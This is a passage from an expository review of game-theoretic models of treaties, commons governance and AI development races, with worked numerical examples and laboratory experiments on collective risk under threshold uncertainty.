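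The threat works only if the others notice the cheating soon enough. If they took 18 rounds to notice, the cheater would collect 18 each round, a total worth about 153, which is more than the 150 from keeping the agreement. The game also has to continue after someone cheats. Suppose cheating brought a 15% chance of a permanent lead worth 1,000, after which the others could no longer retaliate. Cheating would then be worth 168 (18 + 0.15 × 1,000), again more than 150. A disaster that ended the game would also remove the threat, since a country that expects no later rounds has no future cooperation to lose.

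Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation through repeated interaction, which he lists as patience, endless repetition and perfectly visible actions. The last condition is too strict, because later theorems show that players can cooperate even when they see each other's actions imperfectly. The possibility of a permanent lead is a stronger objection to such cooperation, and models of technology races, in which moving faster means less safety, start from it.

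The economist Scott Barrett identified another weakness of Grim in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). After one country cheats, diplomats can meet again, and all ten countries would rather forgive it and go back to getting 15 each than get 0 forever. A potential cheat can foresee this, so the threat is not credible. Barrett looked for a punishment that the other countries would want to carry out. In the strategy he chose, the cheat holds back for a round while everyone else carries on, which gives each of the others 2. Forgiving at once would give each of them 15 with ten countries and 3 with four, so in both cases they would forgive. With three countries, it would give them only 1, so they would punish. In this example, then, full cooperation is credible among at most three countries, however patient they are.

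### Barrett's treaty model

Barrett reached the same number by another route, this time assuming that every country that signs a treaty keeps its word. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself, which is to carry on. Let c be the cost to a country of holding back, and b the benefit that its restraint gives to every country. If k members hold back, each of them gets

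bk − c.

If they carry on instead, they get 0, so holding back is worthwhile only when k is at least c/b. With c = 5 and b = 2, c/b is 2.5, so the treaty needs three members.

With three members, each gets 1 (3 × 2 − 5). If one left, the other two would each get −1 by holding back, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0. Each member is therefore better off staying. A fourth country wouldn't join, because it gets 6 as an outsider and would get only 3 as a member. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, regardless of how many countries there are. The total payoff is therefore 45 out of a possible 150 with ten countries, and 585 out of a possible 19,500 with a hundred.

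When c/b is larger, a larger treaty is stable, but countries have less to gain from it. If b were 1 and c were 9.5, all ten countries would join, and each would be only 0.5 better off than with no treaty. In Barrett's model, a self-enforcing treaty can include everyone only when it achieves little. Barrett's earlier paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) came to a similar conclusion with two other models.

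Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, which seems to contradict the prediction. Economists call this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements", according to Bård Harstad's survey *On International Cooperation* (2024). Broad treaties tend to require less, which partly explains the mismatch. Countries choose their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, whereas the earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding limits. Only 37 countries committed to those limits, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found them costly.

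The models also make free riding easy by assuming that when one country leaves, the others stay if they still benefit from staying. Harstad describes what happens if countries look further ahead. In a version of the model where a country chooses how far to hold back, and each further step costs more than the last, a treaty of three is stable and a treaty of four is not, because one member can leave without setting off further departures. But in a treaty of five, a member considering leaving knows that the remaining four would shrink to three, which is bad enough to keep it in. Treaties of eight, 13 and 20 are stable for the same reason. Stable treaties can therefore have more than three members, although every version leaves some countries with a reason to stay out.

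A high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty works unless the members gave up something substantial and the countries that mattered most took part. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states mostly comply with their treaties even though sanctions are rare. Political scientists replied that states comply because they promise little more than they would have done anyway. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, but in his model the treaty still achieves less than a third of what it could because most countries never join.

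### Penalties, payments and thresholds

Members can make free riding less attractive by refusing to trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.5, and an outsider saves 3 by staying out. Once seven countries have joined, the penalty of 3.5 outweighs the saving, and everyone else wants to join. With fewer members the penalty is too small, and the treaty may stay stuck at three members. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), linking trade to a public good produces at best this kind of coordination game, in which each country wants to do what enough others are doing. Members must also be willing to bear their own losses from restricting trade. Barrett credits trade restrictions with deterring free riders from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

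Side payments help when countries differ. If one country's restraint costs it a net 3 and is worth 8 to a richer neighbour, the neighbour can pay it 4 and both gain. Harstad reports that such payments may be necessary for a large treaty among very unequal countries, but that in some models they increase pollution. A country may stay out, or behave worse, in the hope that someone will pay it to stop.

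A known catastrophic threshold changes the problem more deeply, because it can make a treaty self-enforcing. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, considers six players with €40 each, using the payoffs of a laboratory game. If they contribute €120 in total, they avoid a disaster and keep what is left. If they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing everything. Under a treaty in which each pays €20, no player gains by leaving. If one left, the other five would pay only €84 in total, knowing that the player outside the treaty would rather pay the missing €36 than face the disaster. That player would keep €4 instead of €20.

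Uncertainty about the threshold brings free riding back. Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between €100 and €140 with equal probability, and the players have again paid €20 each. One more euro lowers the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points. Each player would lose €18 on average in a disaster, so the reduction is worth about 45 cents to the player who pays and about €2.70 to the group. The player therefore keeps the euro, even though the group would gain from the payment. Barrett found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters far less.

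Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how easy gene synthesis must become, before a catastrophe is likely. On Barrett's account, finding such a threshold would do more for an agreement than showing that the catastrophe would be even worse. The exception is when a country gains more protection from its own restraint than it gives up, so that b exceeds c and it will hold back whatever others do. For example, a government would stop its own project without a treaty if it came to believe that the project would probably kill its own citizens.

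The linear model also assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount of safety. With some technologies, a single careless developer might cause a disaster, so restraint by nine out of ten would achieve nothing. This can make agreement easier, because each party knows its own choice is decisive. Suppose holding back loses each of ten parties 5, but each gains 20 if all ten do it and nothing otherwise. If the others hold back, none would give up the 20 to save 5. But safety then depends on the least careful party. If each of the ten has a 95% chance of seeing the danger and acting sensibly, and their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

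### Commons governed by their users

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that people are as trapped as these models imply. Unlike the two suspects, whom the police keep apart, fishers who share a bay can talk, watch each other and change the rules. Ostrom studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. As with public goods, it is hard to keep people from using them, but what one person takes is no longer available to others.

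Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and compared the ones that recorded enough detail. None of the groups in them used anything like Grim, the strategy of permanently ending cooperation after one violation. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than of government-run systems. But in groups whose members didn't know each other and couldn't communicate, people overused the resource much as the standard theory predicts.

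Ostrom hoped to find the particular rules that made groups succeed, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead, she identified eight broader "design principles" that long-lived systems tended to have and failed ones tended to lack. About two thirds of more than 100 later studies supported them. The table applies them to a technology with few developers and worldwide effects.

| Design principle | What it requires | Does the technology meet it? |
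|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: the developers are few and known, but the effects have no borders |
| Fitting, fair rules | Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | No: developers take the profits, and outsiders bear much of the risk |
| Participation | Most people under the rules can help to change them | Developers can, but most people at risk cannot |
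| Monitoring | Monitors answerable to the users watch the users and the resource | Partly: large facilities are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Graduated penalties | Penalties start small and rise with repeated breaches | Only for breaches that do limited harm |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Sometimes within a country, seldom between rival states |
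| Right to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | Yes for states, but competition law may stop companies from agreeing to slow down |
| Nested layers | Small bodies work within larger ones | Partly: companies and states have rules, but there is little above them |

The most serious failure is the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk. A fisher who empties the bay will soon catch nothing, but a developer can sell a product for years while the danger falls mostly on people who never bought it. Graduated penalties fail because a first breach might be catastrophic. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by penalising earlier lapses, such as a skipped safety test, but they would still have to persuade developers to accept penalties at all. *Learning from regulatory failure*, a laboratory study of enforcement in shared commons, found that only about a third of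 the groups set up a system of penalties.

Ostrom's groups also had help that states lack. Barrett points out that one of her best-known examples, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, was run by a cooperative that already had authority under national law. Many of her successful groups also had a long time to correct their rules, which developers of a new technology may not have.

Dasdan finds AI harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on all eight dimensions he considers. For example, AI's military and civilian uses are harder to separate, and inspectors would find it harder to check what a developer is doing. His paper is preliminary, and his claim that AI is harder to govern by orders of magnitude rests on an index that nobody can check against experience. He also argues that low barriers to entry make AI harder to control, which is fair for small systems but less so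 for the most advanced ones, since few companies can afford to build them.

### Many overlapping bodies

In reply to pessimists, Ostrom argued against waiting for a single global authority. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many formally independent centres of decision overlap and adjust to each other. Her early evidence came from American police forces. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared large central departments with small ones that served similar neighbourhoods in several cities, and found no case in which the large department did better. Some services, though, such as radio communication and crime laboratories, worked more efficiently with few providers.

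Barrett's own arithmetic partly supports her view. Suppose the ten countries form two separate treaties of three members each. Six countries hold back, and each member gets 7 (6 × 2 − 5). If a member left, its treaty would collapse and it would get only the 6 that the other treaty provides, so it stays. The world gets 90 instead of 45. A third treaty of three would raise the total to 135 out of a possible 150. Harstad cites a similar finding by Geir Asheim and colleagues, whose model showed that two agreements can leave every country better off than a single global one.

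For a new technology, this would mean treaties among small groups of states working alongside national regulators, insurers and the companies' own safety rules. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review that de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum on government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by developers. They find that none of these can solve every collective action problem in AI and suggest a mixture. They also distinguish races, where the developers' interests conflict with society's, from tasks such as agreeing on technical standards, where interests mostly align. Overlapping bodies can probably manage these tasks without much enforcement.

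The polycentric argument is strongest when harm adds up gradually, as pollution does, because each additional group that holds back makes everyone a little safer. It is weaker when a single developer can cause a disaster. If nine out of ten countries join three separate treaties of three members each, the tenth remains unbound, and the disaster might start there. Overlapping bodies also add little protection if they share the same flaws.

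Theory of this kind can show when cooperation is possible, but not how often people cooperate when they could. It can also rule out some proposals, such as a treaty that relies on threats nobody would want to carry out. Many repeated games allow both full cooperation and none, and the mathematics doesn't determine which the players will reach. The answers also depend on b and c, which nobody has measured for a transformative technology. If one country's restraint is worth 2 to each country and requires that country to give up 5, only three countries will sign. If it is worth 6 to each, every country would hold back without a treaty. Governments that disagree about the danger may disagree about which case they are in.

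## Mathematical models of technology races

A technology race is a competition between firms or states to develop a technology first, in which taking care slows a developer down. The order in which they act matters, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because the first to finish takes most of the prize and a developer that slows down may lose it for good. Economists have modelled races for patents since the 1970s. Newer models, most of them written with AI in mind, add the possibility that a careless winner causes a disaster. In some of these, developers race however great the danger, while in others enough danger makes them slow down even without a regulator.

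### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

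Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = µ/(en),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than that. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, yet cutting safety improves its odds as much as before. The danger falls if teams dislike each other less, or if µ is larger, which means that skill counts for more and recklessness for less.

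Knowledge also raises the danger. If the two teams learn their own capabilities but not each other's, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%. A strong team stays careful, but a weak one cuts its precautions because it has little chance of winning safely anyway. If they learn each other's capabilities as well, the chance rises to 42%. The stronger team then lowers its safety level just far enough that its rival would gain nothing by undercutting it. A team with a large lead can still take precautions, but one that is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

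Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

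In this model each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. A team can use what it learns about a rival to decide how reckless to be, but it can't reward the rival's restraint or punish its haste. This makes the model a poor guide to inspections and treaties, since the point of inspecting a rival is to be able to respond.

### When everyone shares the loss

Many people expect a big enough danger to frighten competitors into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everyone suffers the disaster equally. Two players compete to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive work. The technology is worth V, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

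first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

With V = 40, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, the first player expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40. Deploying therefore leads to an expected loss, but one that is 22 smaller than the loss from coming second. If D doubles to 400, the expected losses rise to 58 and 80. The difference is still 22 because the expected loss from the disaster is the same for both players.

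Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5, above which going first is better than going second, to 62.5, above which going first is profitable. A larger D raises the upper end but not the lower end, so the region grows with the danger. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the technology was worth 112.5.

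A player has more reason to race if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AI is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it expects to lose 60 by coming second, and the advantage of going first grows from 22 to 42. This added incentive grows with D, so the player most worried about disaster may hurry the most. Tan concludes that a serious but survivable accident would not end the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

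This argument is weak because it compares going first only with going second. If neither player deploys, each gets 0, which is better than losing 18. A player who trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, so with these numbers mutual restraint is as stable as a race. Tan leaves out this possibility by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will press on. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the RAND Corporation, came to a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 by letting the players choose before the race begins. In their model, restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan has shown only that danger can't stop players who expect each other to press on.

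Tan's two remedies would change the payoffs directly. In the first, each player would post a bond before deployment and forfeit it for releasing an AI without a safety certificate. To match the planner's choice, the bond would have to equal 2D, twice what each player would lose in the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this if D were the loss from global ruin, but a smaller bond would still narrow the suicide region. In the second, the winner would promise the loser a share of the prize, about 44% in the example, but somebody would have to enforce that promise against the winner of a race for dominance.

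### When firms slow down on their own

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a shared disaster that would end their profits forever. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, rises or stays level as the gap between the more capable firm and the threshold widens. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

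A firm's profit grows at rate α while it develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate β while its rival does. Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both pace, at g(α − β). With a discount rate r and a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold, the values of the two courses, as multiples of current yearly profit, are

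pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing, so the condition requires the danger to be at least as large as the lost growth. If the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

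For example, if α = 20% a year, β = 10%, r = 30% and g = ½, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both pace. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is 5% a year or more. At exactly 5%, both are worth four years' profit.

A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down if its rival never does. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but is hurt less by the other's progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 10% a year, without that benefit. The table shows the outcomes on either side of the two cutoffs, with the value of pacing fixed at 4.0 years' profit. The last column applies to firms that can temporarily hide their progress.

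| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of racing, in years' profit | Stable outcomes when progress is visible | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | Only racing | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | Racing or pacing | About 10 months |
| 9% | 3.4 | Racing or pacing | About 6 years |
| 12% | 3.1 | Only pacing | Any length |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A regulator or a public agreement could achieve the most with the least force in this region, since the firms only need a reason to expect restraint from each other.

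In the "low risk" region, where only racing is possible, a 3% annual risk still amounts to about a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms race anyway because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to pace.

A leader at the threshold will wait for its follower to catch up, and then the two advance together. But a leader already far above the threshold does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from ½ to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

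A company may use a new system internally for months before outsiders know about it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay L. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long, building a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival then races too but never closes the gap. A longer delay lets the firm that broke the agreement gain more before its rival responds. At a hazard of 6% a year, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is shorter than about 10 months. Under a weaker test of stability, mutual racing also remains possible at any hazard if there is a delay.

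In the middle region, the threat that one breach will start a permanent race keeps hidden firms pacing. Barrett's objection to Grim applies here too, since both firms might prefer to forgive the breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could instead shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. Both can be right, because a firm that can still change course can use the knowledge to match a rival's restraint, but a team that decides only once can use it only to judge how many precautions to drop. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when neither side is close to the goal, but thinks that near the end it might push the slower side to deploy something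 unsafe before its rival can finish.

### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much faster competing companies would develop AI than they would under a common rule. In its model, three AI companies each choose a share of their computing capacity to spend on making their AI more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a company that moves more slowly reaches each level of capability better prepared.

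| Arrangement | Share of computing on capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is an input to the model, so it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. The 6% follows from these inputs and from further assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger. The full common rule would nearly halt capability research, but the period would still end after 69 months because computing capacity doubles every six months. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave a 47%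 chance of catastrophe.

The rule is best for the companies as a group but not for society, because it leaves out the customers who would have to wait for better products and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm.

Gan traces the racing to two causes. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Each also wants to win a commercial prize that depends partly on arriving early. In the model, a company with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

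To compare the two causes, Gan asks how much a further month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) before a company would accept it. Under a common rule the answer is 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. For a racing company it is

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

The first term is three times the discount rate because the company counts only a third of the danger. The second term is the effect of the contest. In it, 0.075 is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for each month of delay.

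How much of the catastrophe risk each cause explains depends on which one we remove first. Removing the contest first, so that speed no longer helps to win the prize, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each company instead first counts all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The causes multiply each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger in effect triples the weight it puts on every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

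These percentages are less certain than they look, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend exactly half their computing on research. The contest was therefore bound to account for whatever the other motives did not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of shared danger would be enough to produce that much racing without any contest.

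Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much as before from going faster. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. If the companies made the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%.

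A fall from 75% to 54% is still a large gain, and the model probably exaggerates how far the companies would offset it. In the model, they take all the extra research computing from what they use to serve customers, but lose no revenue. Gan also doesn't model what auditors might uncover. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that pacing could become easier if auditors revealed each company's internal progress to the others, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

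In Gan's model, a single company achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. A promise to follow the rule wouldn't last either, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

Companies could reach the common pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger that its work increased. In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely, and publication would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

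### How fast to let a technology spread

Race models deal mainly with developers, but a regulator may also have to decide how quickly the rest of the economy should adopt a new technology whose dangers nobody yet understands. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this choice in a model with many sectors, where society learns about the risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Waiting gives society a chance to learn of a danger while few sectors depend on the technology. Slow adoption is therefore one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since it keeps the technology easy to change for longer.

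Their most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster, if its potential damage is large and grows with its productivity. Suppose using the technology this year would bring a sector a gain of 5, but there is a 10% chance of harm that would start at 2 a year, grow at the rate the technology improved, and continue forever because the sector could not switch back. At a discount rate of 10%, the harm has a present value of 2/(0.10 − growth rate). If the technology improves by 2% a year, the present value is 25 and the expected harm is 2.5, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt now. If it improves by 8% a year, the present value is 100 and the expected harm is 10, so the sector should wait. Faster improvement would also make the technology more useful later, but the sector can still have most of that benefit after waiting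 a year.

In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage they cause. A tax on all use of the technology would help, but the paper finds that a rule that treats every sector alike is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors might work best. This would be difficult for regulators, who would have to know which sectors are risky before the harm appears. Limits on adoption also wouldn't address a danger that arises inside a developer's own laboratory.

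### Which assumptions decide the results

The models disagree largely because they differ on whether a developer's restraint can affect what its rivals do next. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so restraint only lets it win the prize. In Gan's, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can promise to stay slow only as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh allow such conditional restraint and find that danger can then slow both firms. Their result depends on the favourable assumptions that there are only two firms, that both know exactly where the safety threshold is, and that safety improves at a steady pace whatever they do. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that the second assumption matters a great deal, because uncertainty about a threshold brings back free riding.

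Economists could measure some of what the models assume. They could estimate the value of a lead from how customers and revenue move when a rival releases a better product, although they would learn little from such data about a lead that brought lasting military or political dominance. Researchers can track how quickly safety methods improve on existing tests, but they don't know how well the tests measure the danger. This gap is especially serious for Gan's model. If time brought no new safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not call for it.

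The hazard rate is the hardest quantity to measure because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, there is no series of similar events to count. Developers may also act on different estimates of it. A developer that estimates the hazard at 3% a year and one that estimates it at 12% would be in different regions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the first would see no reason to pace.

None of these models includes a regulator that makes mistakes. Gan assumes that the common rule binds every company, and Acemoglu and Lensman work out the best policy without asking whether a real agency could find it or keep to it. The models can therefore show how much a reliable institution would be worth, but not whether one is likely to exist. The delay before rivals learn of a developer's progress is easier to measure than most of the other quantities, because companies already know when they finish a system and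 when they release it. A law could require them to report both dates to an independent evaluator, and could shorten the delay by requiring earlier disclosure.

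## Laboratory experiments on shared danger and racing

In models of treaties and races, players know their own interests and act on them. Experimenters can test whether people do the same by having volunteers play such games for money.

### Groups facing a known danger

Most of these experiments adapt a game from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). As in Barrett's example, six players start with €40 each and must raise €120 between them or risk losing whatever they have left. The players are students, and the experimenters tell them the chance of loss at the start. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. A player who pays €2 every round contributes €20 in total, which is a fair share of the target. Nobody gets the contributions back, because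 the money pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

Five of the ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one in ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

The payoffs can explain the failures at the two lower probabilities. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% chance of loss and €20 at a 50% chance, so the group gains nothing by cooperating. At a 90% chance, players who pay nothing keep an average of only €4. Half of the groups at 90% still missed the target, even though everyone in them had good reason to want it met.

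The students responded to the size of the danger, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race. But the students' task was easier than that of competing developers, because nobody won a prize for finishing first and everyone knew exactly how much restraint would be enough.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett's treaty theory predicts that players will cooperate to avoid a known threshold and free ride when its location is uncertain. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups almost always avoided the threshold when they knew its location, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when the location was uncertain.

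Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. Ten players each had €11 to spend and another €20 at risk. A player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges and then bought their chips in a single round.

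Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, and the group's total is already within that range. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, so to the player who buys it the chip is worth

15/w + 0.05

euros. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player will buy one only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

| Threshold, in chips | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
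|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the decisive chip | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The groups' success dropped where the theory predicted it would. Even with the widest range, a chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, twice its price, so the groups failed because of free riding, not because protection cost too much. With the narrowest range, most groups failed even though selfish players had reason to buy. Each condition had only ten groups, so the 40% represents four groups.

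Uncertainty may shrink as a danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning halfway through the game could rescue cooperation. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia for a version of the six-player game in which each player had $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

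Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% paid at least $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain, 40% of those warned that it lay between $84 and $156, and 70% of those warned that it lay between $108 and $132. The more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups per condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. The $120 mark is also a lenient standard, because only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning paid the $132, just $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

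In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell made the task harder for 750 adults, who played online in groups of five. When a known threshold required half of the players' money, all 25 groups reached it. When it required three quarters, 64% did, and that fell to 28% when the threshold's location was uncertain. Other groups began with the easier target and learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They paid more after the warning, but only 28% to 36% reached the harder target. A known threshold therefore helps less when restraint is expensive, as it would be for a company that had to give up most of its expected profits.

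These games also show how reliable promises are. Hurlstone and colleagues report that when players know the threshold, what they propose for the group, what they pledge and what they pay are usually close together. When they don't know it, they tend to pledge less than the group's target requires and then pay less than they pledged.

A regulator could set its own clear threshold, such as a test result above which nobody may release a product. In the laboratory, players believed in the threshold because the experimenters had announced it and would enforce it. But developers who doubted that the danger began at the regulator's threshold would have less reason to respect it.

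### Talking, voting and punishing

Even very limited communication helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 students in Kunming, China, played a similar game with a 50% chance of loss. Between rounds, players in some groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see each other's answers. This raised the success rate from just over 50% to more than 90% in groups of three, from just over 30% to about 60% in groups of seven, and from about 10% to about 20% in groups of 11. Two repetitions, one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave similar results.

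Communication helped because players who weren't free riding gave up less readily when their group fell behind. Free riders paid no more than they did without it. Larger groups did worse, as Olson's theory predicts, and communication didn't make up for their size. The few companies leading a technology race are closer in number to the smaller groups, but they have more to gain from misleading each other than the players did.

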